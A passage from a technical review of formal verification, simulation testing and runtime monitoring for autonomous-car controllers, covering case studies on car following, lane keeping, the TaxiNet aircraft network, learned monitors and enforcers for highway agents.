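The last row also depends on the brakes. Vin and colleagues assumed that full braking slows the car as intended in at least 99 percent of cases. The tool adds the possible failures, 4.41 percent for perception and 1 percent for braking, to get 5.41 percent. This addition is valid even if the two kinds of failure tend to occur together. If the engineer obtained the pieces of evidence independently, their confidence levels multiply, so two at 99.9 percent give 99.8 percent.

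The tests counted errors of more than 0.1 metres in the measured distance, but many of these errors would not bring the car within 5 metres of the vehicle ahead. The true failure rate may therefore be well below 5.41 percent.

Comparing the two columns casts doubt on the guarantees. If the simulated sensors had met them, perception should have been accurate in about 96 percent of scenes in the tests without the proof. It was accurate in 93.9 percent, which is lower even than the 94.6 percent in scenes that the guarantees do not cover. Either the simulated sensors sometimes failed to meet their guarantees or the two experiments differed in some other way. If a guarantee is false, a proof that relies on it would give a stronger bound than is justified.

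The case study also contains no trained network. It simulates the camera's distance reading by adding random noise to the true distance, and leaves out the long periods of missed detection and the lasting errors that cause most trouble in car following.

The second case study is a drone that flies along a wall in the wind. It must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, but it must move closer to the wall when it is at least 5.5 metres away, and closer to the floor when it is at least 5 metres above it. The requirement to move closer serves the same purpose as the upper limit of the band. The proof covered 53 percent of scenes, and no simulated flight broke a rule. Without the proof, eight hours of tests, with 1,752 flights, gave a lower bound of 99.61 percent on the probability of passing. With the proof, 3,718 scenes counted as passed, which raised the bound to 99.81 percent.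 Both bounds come from the formula for runs without a failure, at 99.9 percent confidence.

Writing the proofs for the braking system by hand took a long time. An AI coding assistant wrote proofs of similar complexity for the drone in a few minutes. These proofs are no less trustworthy, because Lean checks every step.

Contracts also reduce the work after a change. If engineers retrain the camera network, they repeat the perception tests but keep the proof about the brakes. Contracts save less work when engineers replace the controller, because the new one may take the car into situations where nobody has tested the camera.

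### Scenarios in the wrong proportions

A failure rate estimated in simulation depends on the mix of conditions in the scenario program, so the wrong mix gives the wrong rate. Watson and colleagues show this for TaxiNet, the neural network that interprets a taxiing aircraft's camera images. It judged the heading correctly in 91 percent of bright images and 54 percent of dark ones. They used a table of the network's mistakes in each kind of light to calculate the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline over 40 time steps.

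| Light | Failure probability (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Bright throughout | 3.0 |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3 |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8 |
| Dark throughout | 55.1 |
| Drawn afresh at every step | 30.7 |

The last row gives the rate for all the images combined. That rate is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light and far too low for one that taxis in the dark.

Engineers should therefore report a failure rate for each condition, then weight the rates by how common each condition is. If a follower fails in 1 percent of dry runs and 20 percent of wet ones, its overall rate is about 2 percent when 5 percent of driving is wet, and 4.8 percent when 20 percent of driving is wet. If the weather estimate changes, engineers can recalculate the overall rate without running new simulations.

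If the proportions are unknown, another rule by Watson and colleagues gives an upper limit on the failure probability for any order of stretches. Suppose each stretch has a failure probability of at most 2 percent from any permitted starting state, and cars that don't fail always end the stretch in a permitted state. The probability of a failure within ten stretches is then at most 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. The true rate may be much lower. Neither approach accounts for conditions that the engineer did not think to include.

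### From the simulator to a test track

Running more simulations makes the estimated failure rate more precise but does not reduce the differences between the simulator and real driving. Vin and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the simulated system, and they leave those differences to future work.

Fremont and colleagues measured that difference at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They built a detailed virtual copy of its streets from laser scans and photographs. In the scenario, a car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses at 1 m/s, stops partway and then walks on. The Scenic program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they waited. The researchers then repeated selected safe and unsafe cases from the simulation on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

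Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 percent were also unsafe on the track, and the car hit the dummy in one of them. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3 percent were also safe on the track. The simulator was therefore good at finding cases worth testing with a real car.

The simulator would be less reliable for estimating failure rates. If the same percentages applied, a follower that fails in 2 percent of simulated runs would fail in 7.8 percent of real ones. Most of those failures would come from runs that looked safe in the simulator, because far more runs look safe than fail. The 7.8 percent is only an illustration, since the percentages come from selected cases at one intersection. But even if only a small share of the runs that pass in simulation would fail in reality, those failures can outnumber all the ones the simulator finds.

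Part of the disagreement between the simulator and the track came from variation between runs of the same test. Track results could differ each time because conditions there are harder to control. Simulated results also varied somewhat, because the driving software does not always respond identically to the same situation. Measuring how far a simulator is from reality therefore requires running each test several times, both in simulation and on the track.

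## Proving that neural controllers keep their distance and their lane

Researchers usually prove a learned controller safe in two steps. They first prove which commands are safe in each situation, then use a program to check whether the network ever gives any other command.

### A theorem about a highway driver

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies this approach to a challenge from the ABZ 2025 conference, in which a neural network drives a car on a simulated highway. The model has two cars on a straight lane. The lead car may change its acceleration at any moment, within its physical limits. The follower chooses a new acceleration at intervals that may vary but never exceed T seconds. Its brakes may deliver anything between a guaranteed minimum b and a maximum B.

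No controller can prevent a crash that is already unavoidable, so the theorem needs a starting condition:

x_f + v_f²/(2b) + L < x_l + v_l²/(2B)

Here x_f and x_l are the positions of the follower and the lead vehicle, v_f and v_l are their speeds, and L is the length of a car. The condition compares the points where the two cars would stop. It is the invariant from the 2011 cruise control proof with a car length added, because x_f and x_l are the positions of the cars' reference points.

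The follower may choose any acceleration that leaves it enough room to brake when it next acts. Otherwise it must brake at b or harder. Prebet and colleagues proved that a follower obeying this rule never hits the lead vehicle, however long the drive lasts. KeYmaera X checked the main proof in about 15 seconds.

The network in the challenge outputs one number for each of three actions (brake, keep the speed, or accelerate), and the car carries out the action with the largest number. The table shows the gap each action requires when both cars travel at 10 m/s, using the values from the braking rule (b = 4 m/s², B = 8 m/s², acceleration of 2 m/s², and T = 0.5 seconds).

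| Action | Brake | Keep speed | Accelerate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap must exceed (m) | 6.25 | 11.25 | 14.1 |

To prove a network safe, a program has to verify that, at every combination of speeds, the network never makes the car hold its speed or accelerate when the gap is too short for that action. The theorem then covers the whole drive, because every permitted action leads to a state from which braking can still prevent a collision.

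The theorem concerns only the minimum distance. Braking is always permitted, so a network that stops the car and keeps it stopped would meet this requirement.

Prebet and colleagues also proved a version for a controlled car with another car behind it. In the worst case, the car behind accelerates as hard as it can up to the speed limit, and the controlled car has to get away in time. They checked trained networks only in the role of the follower.

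### Two trained networks that fail the check

The challenge supplied trained networks, but their actions did not match the challenge's written description. In the simulator's default setting, the "brake" action lowers the car's target speed. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore speeds up when it "brakes", because its new target is 15 m/s. Prebet and colleagues trained a new network whose actions set the acceleration directly.

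In 1,000 simulated runs, Prebet and colleagues found no crashes with this network. If those runs were independent random draws, the 95 percent upper bound on its crash rate would be 0.3 percent. The verification program NCubeV then ran for 3.6 hours on the same network and found 14,917 unsafe regions, each a set of situations in which the network outputs an action that the rule forbids. Most network verifiers could not have done this check because they accept only linear conditions, and the rule contains squares of speeds.

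The researchers started new simulations from a representative situation in each region. They found 538 crashes with the simulator's normal lead vehicle and 3,593 with one that made an emergency stop. Many regions produced no crash, since a forbidden action only removes the guarantee. Whether the cars then collide depends on what the lead vehicle does next.

The first 1,000 runs looked so good because of how the simulator was set up. Its other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model and rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn about emergency stops. The simulator also always gave the follower full braking power and seemed to start runs from only a small part of the possible states. When the lead vehicle made an emergency stop and the follower had only its guaranteed minimum braking, the follower crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. The bound of 0.3 percent therefore applied only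 to the simulator's usual traffic.

When training a second network, the researchers made emergency stops common and started 80 percent of runs in states that satisfied the starting condition. They also reduced the network from two layers of 256 neurons to two layers of 16, because verification time grows exponentially with network size. This network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a braking lead vehicle, but NCubeV still found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops. We can't rank the two networks by their number of unsafe regions, because regions differ in size and the second check included up to five cars.

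In 221 of these crashes, the follower would have hit the lead vehicle even if it had braked fully, which the theorem rules out. The simulator's arithmetic caused these crashes. It calculates motion in short steps, and if it uses the speed from the start of each step, a braking car travels too far. With steps of 0.1 seconds, this adds 1.5 metres to the stopping distance from 30 m/s but only 0.5 metres from 10 m/s, so a fast follower can hit a slow lead vehicle that it should have missed by almost a metre. With finer steps, these false crashes disappeared, while nearly all the crashes caused by the network remained.

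The study includes a proved rule for safe following and shows that two networks with no failures in testing break it, so neither network is proved safe.

### Computing every state the car can reach

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states and does not need a rule for safe commands. For example, a program may start with every gap from 20 to 28 metres and every speed from 13 to 14 m/s. It computes a range for the network's commands, then a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats this for each time step.

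In the ARCH-COMP competition, tools analyse neural car controllers together with a model of the car. The cruise control benchmark requires the follower to keep at least a fixed distance plus its speed multiplied by a time headway. Prebet and colleagues point out that such results cover a limited time, whereas their theorem covers drives of any length. A follower that passes a check of a few seconds may still come too close later.

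Unreachable states in the computed set can prevent a program from proving that a safe controller is safe. In an invented example, the lead vehicle drives at a steady 10 m/s and the follower starts at 14 m/s, between 20 and 28 metres behind. The follower has to keep a gap of at least 4 metres plus the distance it travels in one second. Its network chooses a braking rate and holds it for two seconds. The chosen rate falls steadily from 2 m/s² at a gap of 20 metres to zero at 28 metres.

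| Case after two seconds | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Required gap (m) | Margin (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start at 20 m, braking at 2 m/s² | 16 | 10 | 14 | 2 |
| Start at 28 m, no braking | 20 | 14 | 18 | 2 |
| Start at 20 m, no braking (impossible) | 12 | 14 | 18 | −6 |

The true margin after two seconds is 2 metres, whatever the starting gap. But a simple program records only that the gap starts between 20 and 28 metres and that the braking is between 0 and 2 m/s². It does not record how the braking depends on the gap, so it has to allow for a follower that starts close and does not brake, and the set it computes includes a violation that this network never causes.

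Dividing the starting gaps into eight 1-metre ranges solves the problem. Within each range, the braking varies by only 0.25 m/s², and the smallest computed margin is 1 metre. This takes eight calculations instead of one. If the program also divided each of the two speeds into eight ranges, it would need 512 calculations. More precise tools track how the command depends on the state, so they need less splitting, but each calculation requires more computation.

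A longer time horizon makes the problem worse, because each step starts from the enlarged set of the step before. Proofs with invariant sets avoid this build-up. An invariant set is a set of states that the car never leaves once it is inside. A program only has to show that every state in the set leads to a state in the set after one step, because the same argument then applies to every later step.

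### How steering and speed affect each other

Separate proofs for lane keeping and car following may not hold when both controllers operate the same car. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (Xu, Grizzle and colleagues, 2016) describes how each controller affects the other.

Forward speed enters the steering equations in several places. The car's sideways speed relative to the lane is

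sideways speed = ν + v·Δψ

where ν is the sideways speed of the car's body, v is its forward speed and Δψ is the heading error in radians. A heading error of one degree moves the car sideways at 0.17 m/s when it travels at 10 m/s, and at 0.52 m/s when it travels at 30 m/s. The tyres also damp sideways motion less at high speed. In the model, doubling the speed halves this damping.

The required turning rate also depends on speed. A car moving at speed v on a curve of radius R has to turn at v/R radians per second. A curve with a radius of 200 metres requires 0.1 radians per second at 20 m/s and 0.15 at 30 m/s.

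In the other direction, turning changes the forward acceleration:

acceleration = (wheel force − drag)/mass − ν·r

where r is the rate at which the car turns. Xu and colleagues limit ν to 1 m/s and r to 0.3 radians per second, so the last term can be as large as 0.3 m/s². They limit the follower's braking to a comfortable 2.45 m/s². Drag adds at least 0.1 m/s², but turning can take away 0.3, so the proof can rely on only 2.25 m/s².

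Steering affects how early the follower must brake, because turning may weaken its braking. The required gap is at least 0.1 metres plus the distance the follower travels in 1.8 seconds. Suppose the follower is travelling at 30 m/s and comes up behind a lead vehicle driving steadily at 15 m/s. At first the gap shrinks by 15 metres each second, while even full permitted braking shortens the required gap by only about 4 metres each second. The follower must therefore start braking while the gap is still larger than required, by 27 metres if turning may weaken its braking and by 21 metres if it may not. A proof that ignored steering would allow the follower to brake several metres too late.

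### Limits that each controller guarantees to the other

Xu and colleagues connect the two proofs with a contract between the controllers:

| Controller | Assumes | Guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lane keeping | Speed between 15 and 30 m/s | At most 0.9 m from the lane centre, ν at most 1 m/s, r at most 0.3 rad/s |
| Car following | ν·r at most 0.3 m/s² | Speed between 15 and 30 m/s, and the required gap |

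Each proof relies on the other controller's guarantee, but this is not circular as long as the car starts inside both invariant sets. If lane keeping were the first to break its limits, the speed would have stayed between 15 and 30 m/s until then, and the lane-keeping proof rules out a failure at those speeds. The same reasoning applies if car following were the first to fail.

To describe the invariant sets, Xu and colleagues use control barrier functions. Such a function h is positive inside the set and zero at its edge, and the controller has to satisfy

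rate of change of h ≥ −2·h

If h is a spare distance in metres, it may fall at up to 6 m/s when 3 metres are left, at up to 1 m/s when half a metre is left, and not at all when none is left. For lane keeping, an optimisation program searches for a suitable polynomial h and writes the conditions as sums of squares. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the result holds for every permitted speed.

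The two controllers stayed within all the limits when tested together on a curved road in CarSim, a detailed vehicle simulator. Neither contains a neural network, but the method can adjust the commands of any existing controller, including a neural network.

According to *Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming*, one contract can replace another if its assumptions are no stronger and its guarantees are no weaker. The car-following proof would therefore still hold with a new steering controller that works from 10 to 35 m/s, keeps ν·r below 0.2 m/s², and stays within the other lane limits.

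The speed limits in this contract exclude important situations, such as the lead vehicle stopping. The follower then has to slow below 15 m/s, where the lane-keeping proof no longer applies. The proof also assumes that the road never requires a turning rate above 0.1 radians per second. At 30 m/s, this excludes every curve with a radius below 300 metres.

### Checking the code of seven controllers

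*Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to finished C++ programs. Its method, CoCoSaFe, can find programming errors as well as unsafe driving rules.

The study connects lane keeping and car following through tyre grip. On a curve of radius R, the speed may not exceed √(g·μ·R), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction coefficient. With μ at 0.8, the limit is 130 km/h for a radius of 167 metres and 26 km/h for a radius of 6.7 metres, the tightest curve in the study.

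The researchers computed 10 invariant sets for car following, one per curvature, and 13 for lane keeping, one per speed. The car-following sets shrink as curves get tighter, and the lane-keeping sets shrink as speed increases. Each car-following set took between 12 seconds and 6 minutes to compute, and each lane-keeping set took up to about a minute. The same sets work for all controllers that perform the same task.

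The car-following requirement is that the gap stays between 5 and 200 metres and the time headway is at least 0.8 seconds. The 5 metre minimum is the same as in the 5 to 15 metre band, and the 200 metre maximum excludes only a follower that has fallen very far behind.

For ordinary code, a bounded model checker tests whether any state in the set leads out of it within 0.2 seconds. This program explores every path through the code, up to a limit on how often loops repeat. It failed to finish within an hour on a neural network with only 30 hidden neurons, so Nenchev and colleagues divided the check into three steps:

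1. The model checker runs the real network, with all the code around it, on a few selected states.
2. It replaces the network with a tiny one that has the same inputs and outputs, then checks the code that loads and runs it.
3. Marabou, a program made for verifying neural networks, checks whether any state in the invariant set makes the real network give an unsafe command.

The tiny network has three hidden neurons and random weights, so the second step tests only the code, not the driving. The three steps took 21.4 minutes in total, including one minute for Marabou.

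| Controller | Task | Result | Time (min) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | Car following | Unsafe | 3.0 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Car following | Unsafe | 5.1 |
| Model predictive | Car following | Proved safe | 6.1 |
| Neural network | Car following | Unsafe | 21.4 |
| Proportional-integral | Lane keeping | Unsafe | 2.5 |
| Stanley | Lane keeping | Unsafe | 4.9 |
| Model predictive | Lane keeping | Proved safe | 7.8 |

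The two successful controllers predict the car's motion with the same model and limits as the proof. The successful cruise controller also receives the lead vehicle's acceleration, which the other three do not use.

"Unsafe" has a strict meaning here, because the invariant sets are as large as the researchers could make them, and near the edge of such a set only the best possible command may keep the car inside. The neural network failed when the lead vehicle was braking and the car it controlled was braking at nearly the full 4 m/s². A car that normally keeps a longer gap might never get into that situation. An engineer could look for a smaller invariant set that the network stays within. Finding one would still prove the network safe from any start inside that set.

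The results for two of the classical cruise controllers are less informative. The proportional formula, as printed, accelerates a car that is already too fast, and the printed version of the Intelligent Driver Model brakes harder as the gap grows. If the code follows these formulas, we can learn little about the standard controllers from these failures.

The successful cruise controller is safe only behind a lead vehicle that brakes at no more than 2 m/s², half the follower's maximum braking. A lead vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s² stops from 30 m/s in 56 metres, while the follower needs 112 metres. At that speed, the minimum headway of 0.8 seconds gives a gap of only 24 metres.

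Another weakness is that each car-following set treats the curvature as fixed, but a steering command can change it within one step. A follower braking at 4 m/s² needs about 7 seconds to slow from 130 to 26 km/h. To combine the two proofs safely, an engineer would also need a limit on how quickly the curvature can change, or a view of the road far enough ahead to brake in time.

### What the proofs assume about cars and cameras

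All of these proofs use simplified models of cars. Prebet and colleagues assume a straight lane and an acceleration that takes effect immediately. Xu and colleagues include tyre forces but treat grip as fixed. Nenchev and colleagues rely on other software to produce the acceleration and curvature that their controllers request. Engineers can measure delays and braking on a real car and build them into the model, but this makes the safe sets smaller.

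The assumption that sensing is accurate is harder to repair. Nenchev and colleagues assume perfect perception, and Xu and colleagues leave sensor errors to future work. The theorem by Prebet and colleagues applies to the cars' true positions and speeds. As with the braking rule, a following car whose camera network overestimates the gap can obey the proved rule exactly and still be too close.

If the error in the estimated gap never exceeded 3 metres, adding 3 metres to every required gap would restore the guarantee, but engineers don't have such a limit for camera networks in general.

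A proof can treat a missed detection as a longer reaction time. If the camera can lose the lead vehicle for up to one second while the follower holds its last command, the reaction time T rises from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. At 10 m/s, the follower may then accelerate only at gaps above 32 metres, up from 14.1 metres. The proof requires a guaranteed maximum duration for a miss. Long misses are rare, but their duration has no known limit.

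Contracts between lane keeping and car following are also weaker when both use the same camera. The argument that neither controller can fail first holds only if each has correct information about its own part of the car's state, and one bad image can give both controllers wrong information at once.

Verifying the camera network itself would require a description of its inputs. For a controller that receives a gap and two speeds, a few inequalities define every situation to check, but no such inequalities describe every image a camera could produce of a car 10 metres ahead, in any light and weather. The images are also far larger than the inputs in these proofs. The neural cruise controller that Nenchev and colleagues checked receives only three numbers.

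Some camera systems, such as the fisheye follower, also use earlier images. Nenchev and colleagues can handle a controller with a memory by adding the memory's contents to the state. They did this for their proportional-integral controller, which stores a single accumulated error, and their lane-keeping sets then took about twice as long to compute. A memory of several camera images would add thousands of numbers to the state.

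## Watching the car at run time and stepping in

Proofs about neural controllers leave out the camera, and no test programme covers every road in every kind of weather. Engineers can therefore add a runtime monitor or an enforcer. A monitor raises an alarm that makes the car brake or hands control to a human, while an enforcer replaces the controller's unsafe commands with safe ones.

### Why an alarm at 5 metres comes too late

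A follower 7 metres behind the lead vehicle and closing at 4 m/s reaches the band's lower limit of 5 metres in half a second. If the alarm comes only then and the brakes take another half second to act, the gap shrinks by 2 metres before braking starts. Braking at 6 m/s² until the speeds match takes another 1.3 metres, which leaves a gap of 1.7 metres. To keep the gap from falling below 5 metres, the alarm has to come at 8.3 metres, about 0.8 seconds before the follower would reach the limit.

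A monitor's prediction horizon is how far into the future it predicts. According to Seshia and colleagues, engineers usually base it on the time the car needs to carry out its fallback plan. Handing control to a human takes longer than braking, so it needs a longer horizon, but the lead vehicle can also do more in that time.

The prediction is simple arithmetic when the gap and the closing speed are known exactly, but a camera network is harder to monitor. Engineers know what the car has to do, such as staying near the lane centre, but not in which weather, light and road conditions the network will manage it. The written ODD does not settle this. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), some engineers define an ODD by operating conditions and others by properties of the input data, and the two boundaries do not always match. For example,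 a dry road in daylight may be inside the first boundary but outside the second if glare from a low sun produces images unlike any in the training data.

### Learning where a network can be trusted

The Berkeley group that built VerifAI has developed a way to learn a monitor for the ODD from simulations. It treats the driving system as a black box:

1. A program draws scenes from a Scenic description and simulates the car in each one.
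2. It keeps only the quantities that a car could reliably observe on the road.
3. It cuts each run into short windows of fixed length.
4. It labels each window according to whether the car violates its requirement within the prediction horizon.
5. It trains a classifier, often a decision tree, to predict the label from the window.
6. It runs new simulations with this monitor switched on, adds the false and missed alarms to the training data, and trains again.

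*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that the labels can use information the monitor never receives. The simulator provides the true cross-track error, whereas a car on the road has only its estimate.

The choice of inputs matters for the same reason. For the aircraft network TaxiNet, Seshia and colleagues suggest using the weather and the time of day. They advise against using the camera images or the network's output, because either may be at fault.

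A window contains some history, because a single moment can be ambiguous. Suppose a car measures the gap every half second and the horizon is one second. A follower closing in at 2 m/s measures 8 and then 7 metres, and one second later it is at 5 metres, still within the limit. A follower closing in at 4 m/s measures 9 and then 7 metres, and one second later it is at 3. A monitor that receives only the latest gap gets 7 metres in both cases, although the correct answers differ. Two measurements per window are enough to distinguish them.

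Windows should also be short enough to leave out old events. Seshia and colleagues give the example of skid marks on a runway. The aircraft recovers after a small patch, but a long stretch can make it leave the runway, so the monitor needs to check for marks over a fixed period and can ignore anything earlier.

The formal definition of the ODD is strict. Let σ be a window of observations, d the prediction horizon in time steps and φ the set of runs that meet the requirement. Then σ belongs to the ODD if

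for every run τ that produces σ, and every continuation τ′ of d steps, the run τ followed by τ′ is in φ

A perfect monitor therefore raises an alarm even if only one continuation in a thousand ends in a violation. An engineer may accept that risk, because the car would otherwise stop very often.

The group applied the method to a network that estimates a car's cross-track error from camera images. The network has three convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small patches of the image, and another layer of 512 units. Its 99,000 training images all came from a limited range of weather and times of day. The monitor had to identify the resulting limits from how the car drove.

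A single learned monitor can be wrong, so the group also combined several into an ensemble. The simplest ensemble takes a majority vote, and another learns over time which monitor to rely on. The group proved that the estimated risk of a wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of monitors, and the ensembles did better than single monitors in the driving case study.

If each monitor is wrong 10 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is wrong 2.8 percent of the time, and a majority vote of five is wrong 0.9 percent of the time. But monitors trained on similar simulations may share mistakes. If none of the simulations contained fog, all five could fail together in fog.

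Decision trees are popular for this work because engineers can read them. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses fuzzy rules for the same reason. These rules allow a condition to be partly true, and they describe when an object detector works reliably.

### Three scenarios with a parked car

Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, tested a variant of the Berkeley method on a simulated car that must not hit a parked one. A simple lane-following program drives the car, so the thesis does not test the monitor with a neural network.

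The monitor receives five quantities: the distances from the car's front left and front right corners to the parked car, the rates at which these two distances change, and the steering angle. Each window covers five time steps of 0.1 seconds, and the horizon is one second. When the monitor raises an alarm, the car brakes. Training ran for 50 rounds with 2,000 new simulations in each.

In the first scenario, the parked car is ahead and slightly to one side. The cars collide if and only if they are in the same lane, and the monitor also receives this lane information. In the second, both cars start at random places on lane centrelines, and the monitor does not receive the lane information. In the third, the driving car pulls out of a parking space behind the parked car.

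| Scenario | Collisions without monitor (%) | Collisions with monitor (%) | Runs with an alarm (%) | Runs with a late alarm (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same lane or not | 27.4 | 0.0 | 27.4 | 0.0 |
| Random places on the road | 38.4 | 2.5 | 40.2 | 2.5 |
| Pulling out of a space | 35.5 | 5.4 | 74.1 | 5.4 |

A late alarm here means a collision with no alarm one second beforehand. The late-alarm rate equals the collision rate in every scenario, so braking worked whenever the alarm came in time. The remaining collisions happened because the prediction did not trigger the alarm early enough.

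In the third scenario, the monitor prevented most collisions. But it raised an alarm in twice as many runs as would have ended in a collision without it, so at least half of its alarms were unnecessary. Cluitmans could not count the unnecessary alarms exactly, because an alarm changes the random numbers that determine the rest of the simulation. These final tests also reused the scenes that the first training data came from, so the monitor might do worse on new scenes.

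### Why the monitor became over-sensitive

Cluitmans attributes the extra alarms to overfitting: the tree had adapted to individual collisions in its training data instead of the general pattern. The tree's structure contributes to this because each branch compares one quantity with one threshold, while the danger depends on combinations of quantities. For example, a car driving straight at a parked one hits it within a second if the distance in metres is smaller than the closing speed in metres per second. On a graph of distance against speed, this boundary is a diagonal line, but the tree's boundaries can only be horizontal or vertical. The tree therefore has to approximate the diagonal with many small steps, and a few collisions in the training data can decide the answer for a whole step.

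Pulling out of a space makes the boundary more complicated, because the car starts out pointing towards the parked car and then steers away. The same distance and closing speed can precede a collision or a normal departure, depending on the steering. During training, the tree for this scenario grew from 213 to 415 nodes, compared with 133 to 213 in the second scenario. Its alarm rate came close to 100 percent in some later rounds, and Cluitmans judges the monitor was better near the start.

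The repeated training may have added to the confusion. When a correct alarm makes the car brake and prevents a collision, the recorded run contains no violation, so the labelling treats the alarm as false. Without the alarm, the same situation would get the opposite label. An engineer could avoid such contradictions by simulating what would have happened if the car had not braked. Cluitmans suggests trying random forests, which combine many decision trees, or neural networks, but did not test either.

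### Overriding a highway agent

A simple rule can also override a learned controller's commands. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues built an enforcer for the pre-trained agents of the ABZ 2025 challenge, for which Prebet and colleagues proved a safe driving rule. At each decision, the enforcer calculates the RSS distance. If the gap is shorter than that, it replaces the agent's command with "slower". A second rule commands "faster" when the gap exceeds the RSS distance by a set percentage, such as 70 percent. Between the two thresholds, the enforcer leaves the agent's command unchanged.

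The table gives results for two kinds of agent on a single lane with one decision per second. Training penalized the base agent for collisions and rewarded the adversarial agent for them. Each run lasted up to 100 seconds, and the speeds are calculated from the average distance travelled.

| Agent | Enforcer's rule | Crashes in 50 runs | Average speed (m/s) | Commands replaced (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
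| Base | None | 0 | 9.7 | – |
| Base | Worst-case distance | 0 | 0.8 | 14.7 |
| Base | RSS distance | 0 | 8.9 | 21.1 |
| Base | RSS distance and "faster" | 0 | 14.4 | 40.3 |
| Adversarial | None | 50 | – | – |
| Adversarial | Worst-case distance | 0 | 13.4 | 63.0 |
| Adversarial | RSS distance | 0 | 14.7 | 51.0 |
| Adversarial | RSS distance and "faster" | 0 | 14.7 | 51.0 |

The worst-case distance assumes that the follower drives at top speed and the lead vehicle is stationary. This rule brought the base agent almost to a standstill, even though it replaced few commands. It made the car drop back until no vehicle was in view, and then the enforcer switched off. The base agent tends to slow down on an empty road, so it came to a halt by itself. The adversarial agent always speeds up, so it did not have this problem.

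An enforcer that sets only a minimum distance can therefore make the car stop following the one ahead, a failure that the upper limit of the band rules out. The "faster" rule prevented this and raised the base agent's average speed by about half compared with driving without an enforcer.

Across all the experiments, which included a three-lane road and a version with two decisions per second, there were 210 crashes in 400 runs without the enforcer and one in 800 with it. But the adversarial agent caused 200 of the 210. The base agent crashed only on the three-lane road, in 10 of 100 runs, and the enforcer prevented all of these crashes.

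The one remaining crash happened because the car observes only the four nearest vehicles ahead. Vehicles in other lanes took all four places, so the lead vehicle went unobserved until the car overtook one of them. With two decisions per second, this crash did not recur in 100 runs, but the crash rate could still be as high as 3 percent at 95 percent confidence.

Bombarda and colleagues also used a model checker to prove that the rules give the intended command in each situation, but not that the command prevents a crash. If the enforcer used the simulator's default setting, the "slower" command only lowered the target speed, which did not guarantee the braking that RSS assumes. The simulator's gentle traffic rarely tested that braking.

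### A speed limit that depends on the distance

Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, enforce a minimum distance of 10 metres for adaptive cruise control. They calculate the highest safe speed at each distance:

V_safe = √(V_f² + 2·K·(d − 10))

Here V_f is the lead vehicle's speed, K is the follower's strongest braking and d is the distance between them. If the lead vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and K is 6 m/s², the follower may drive at 23.5 m/s when it is 40 metres behind, but only at 13.9 m/s at 10 metres.

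The RSS formula with 10 metres added gives the same curve if the follower reacts instantly and both cars brake equally hard. The curve therefore requires a larger gap than necessary when the lead vehicle holds its speed, but it does not allow for a reaction time or for a lead vehicle with stronger brakes.

The researchers divide the curve into four segments and permit fewer commands as the distance shrinks. The controller sends a command once a second, and the enforcer can pass it on, delay it or suppress it. The enforcer also calculates the motion between commands and can insert a command of its own. This matters because a follower closing at 4 m/s comes 4 metres nearer between two commands from the controller.

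In the worked example, a deliberately faulty controller eventually brings the car within 10 metres of the lead vehicle. The table shows what the enforcer does with the same commands.

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Speed allowed by the curve (m/s) | Enforcer's action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 98.9 | 10.0 | 35.5 | Holds back "accelerate" |
| 1.29 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 35.7 | Releases "accelerate" |
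| 5.22 | 100.0 | 19.4 | 35.7 | Inserts "cruise" |
| 9.00 | 79.2 | 19.4 | 32.0 | Suppresses "accelerate" |
| 10.67 | 70.0 | 19.4 | 30.2 | Inserts "decelerate" |

After 15 seconds, the follower is 55.6 metres behind and closing at only 1.2 m/s. The enforcer keeps the distance, but every time it steps in, the car is far below the speed that the curve allows. The thresholds at 100 and 70 metres are the same at every speed. Sarwar and colleagues require an enforcer to change only commands that break the specification, but this specification is much stricter than a 10-metre minimum. A threshold that also depended on speed would leave the controller more freedom.

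The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per command on average, so computing time is no obstacle. The example covers one sequence of commands with exact measurements and a lead vehicle at constant speed.

### The cost of false alarms

A missed alarm can cause a crash, so Cluitmans recommends that monitors err towards false alarms. But false alarms soon become a problem too. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) measured the false alarms from a simple monitor that uses a laser scanner to detect obstacles and calculate braking distances. It checked a simulated car ten times a second and gave a false alarm in 0.4 to 1 percent of the checks made when the car was safe. That is one every 10 to 25 seconds on average, although they probably come in bursts.

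Danger is rare on real roads, so most alarms would be false even with a better monitor. Suppose one window in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor detects 99 percent of dangerous windows but also raises an alarm in 1 percent of safe ones. It would then raise about 100 false alarms for each correct one.

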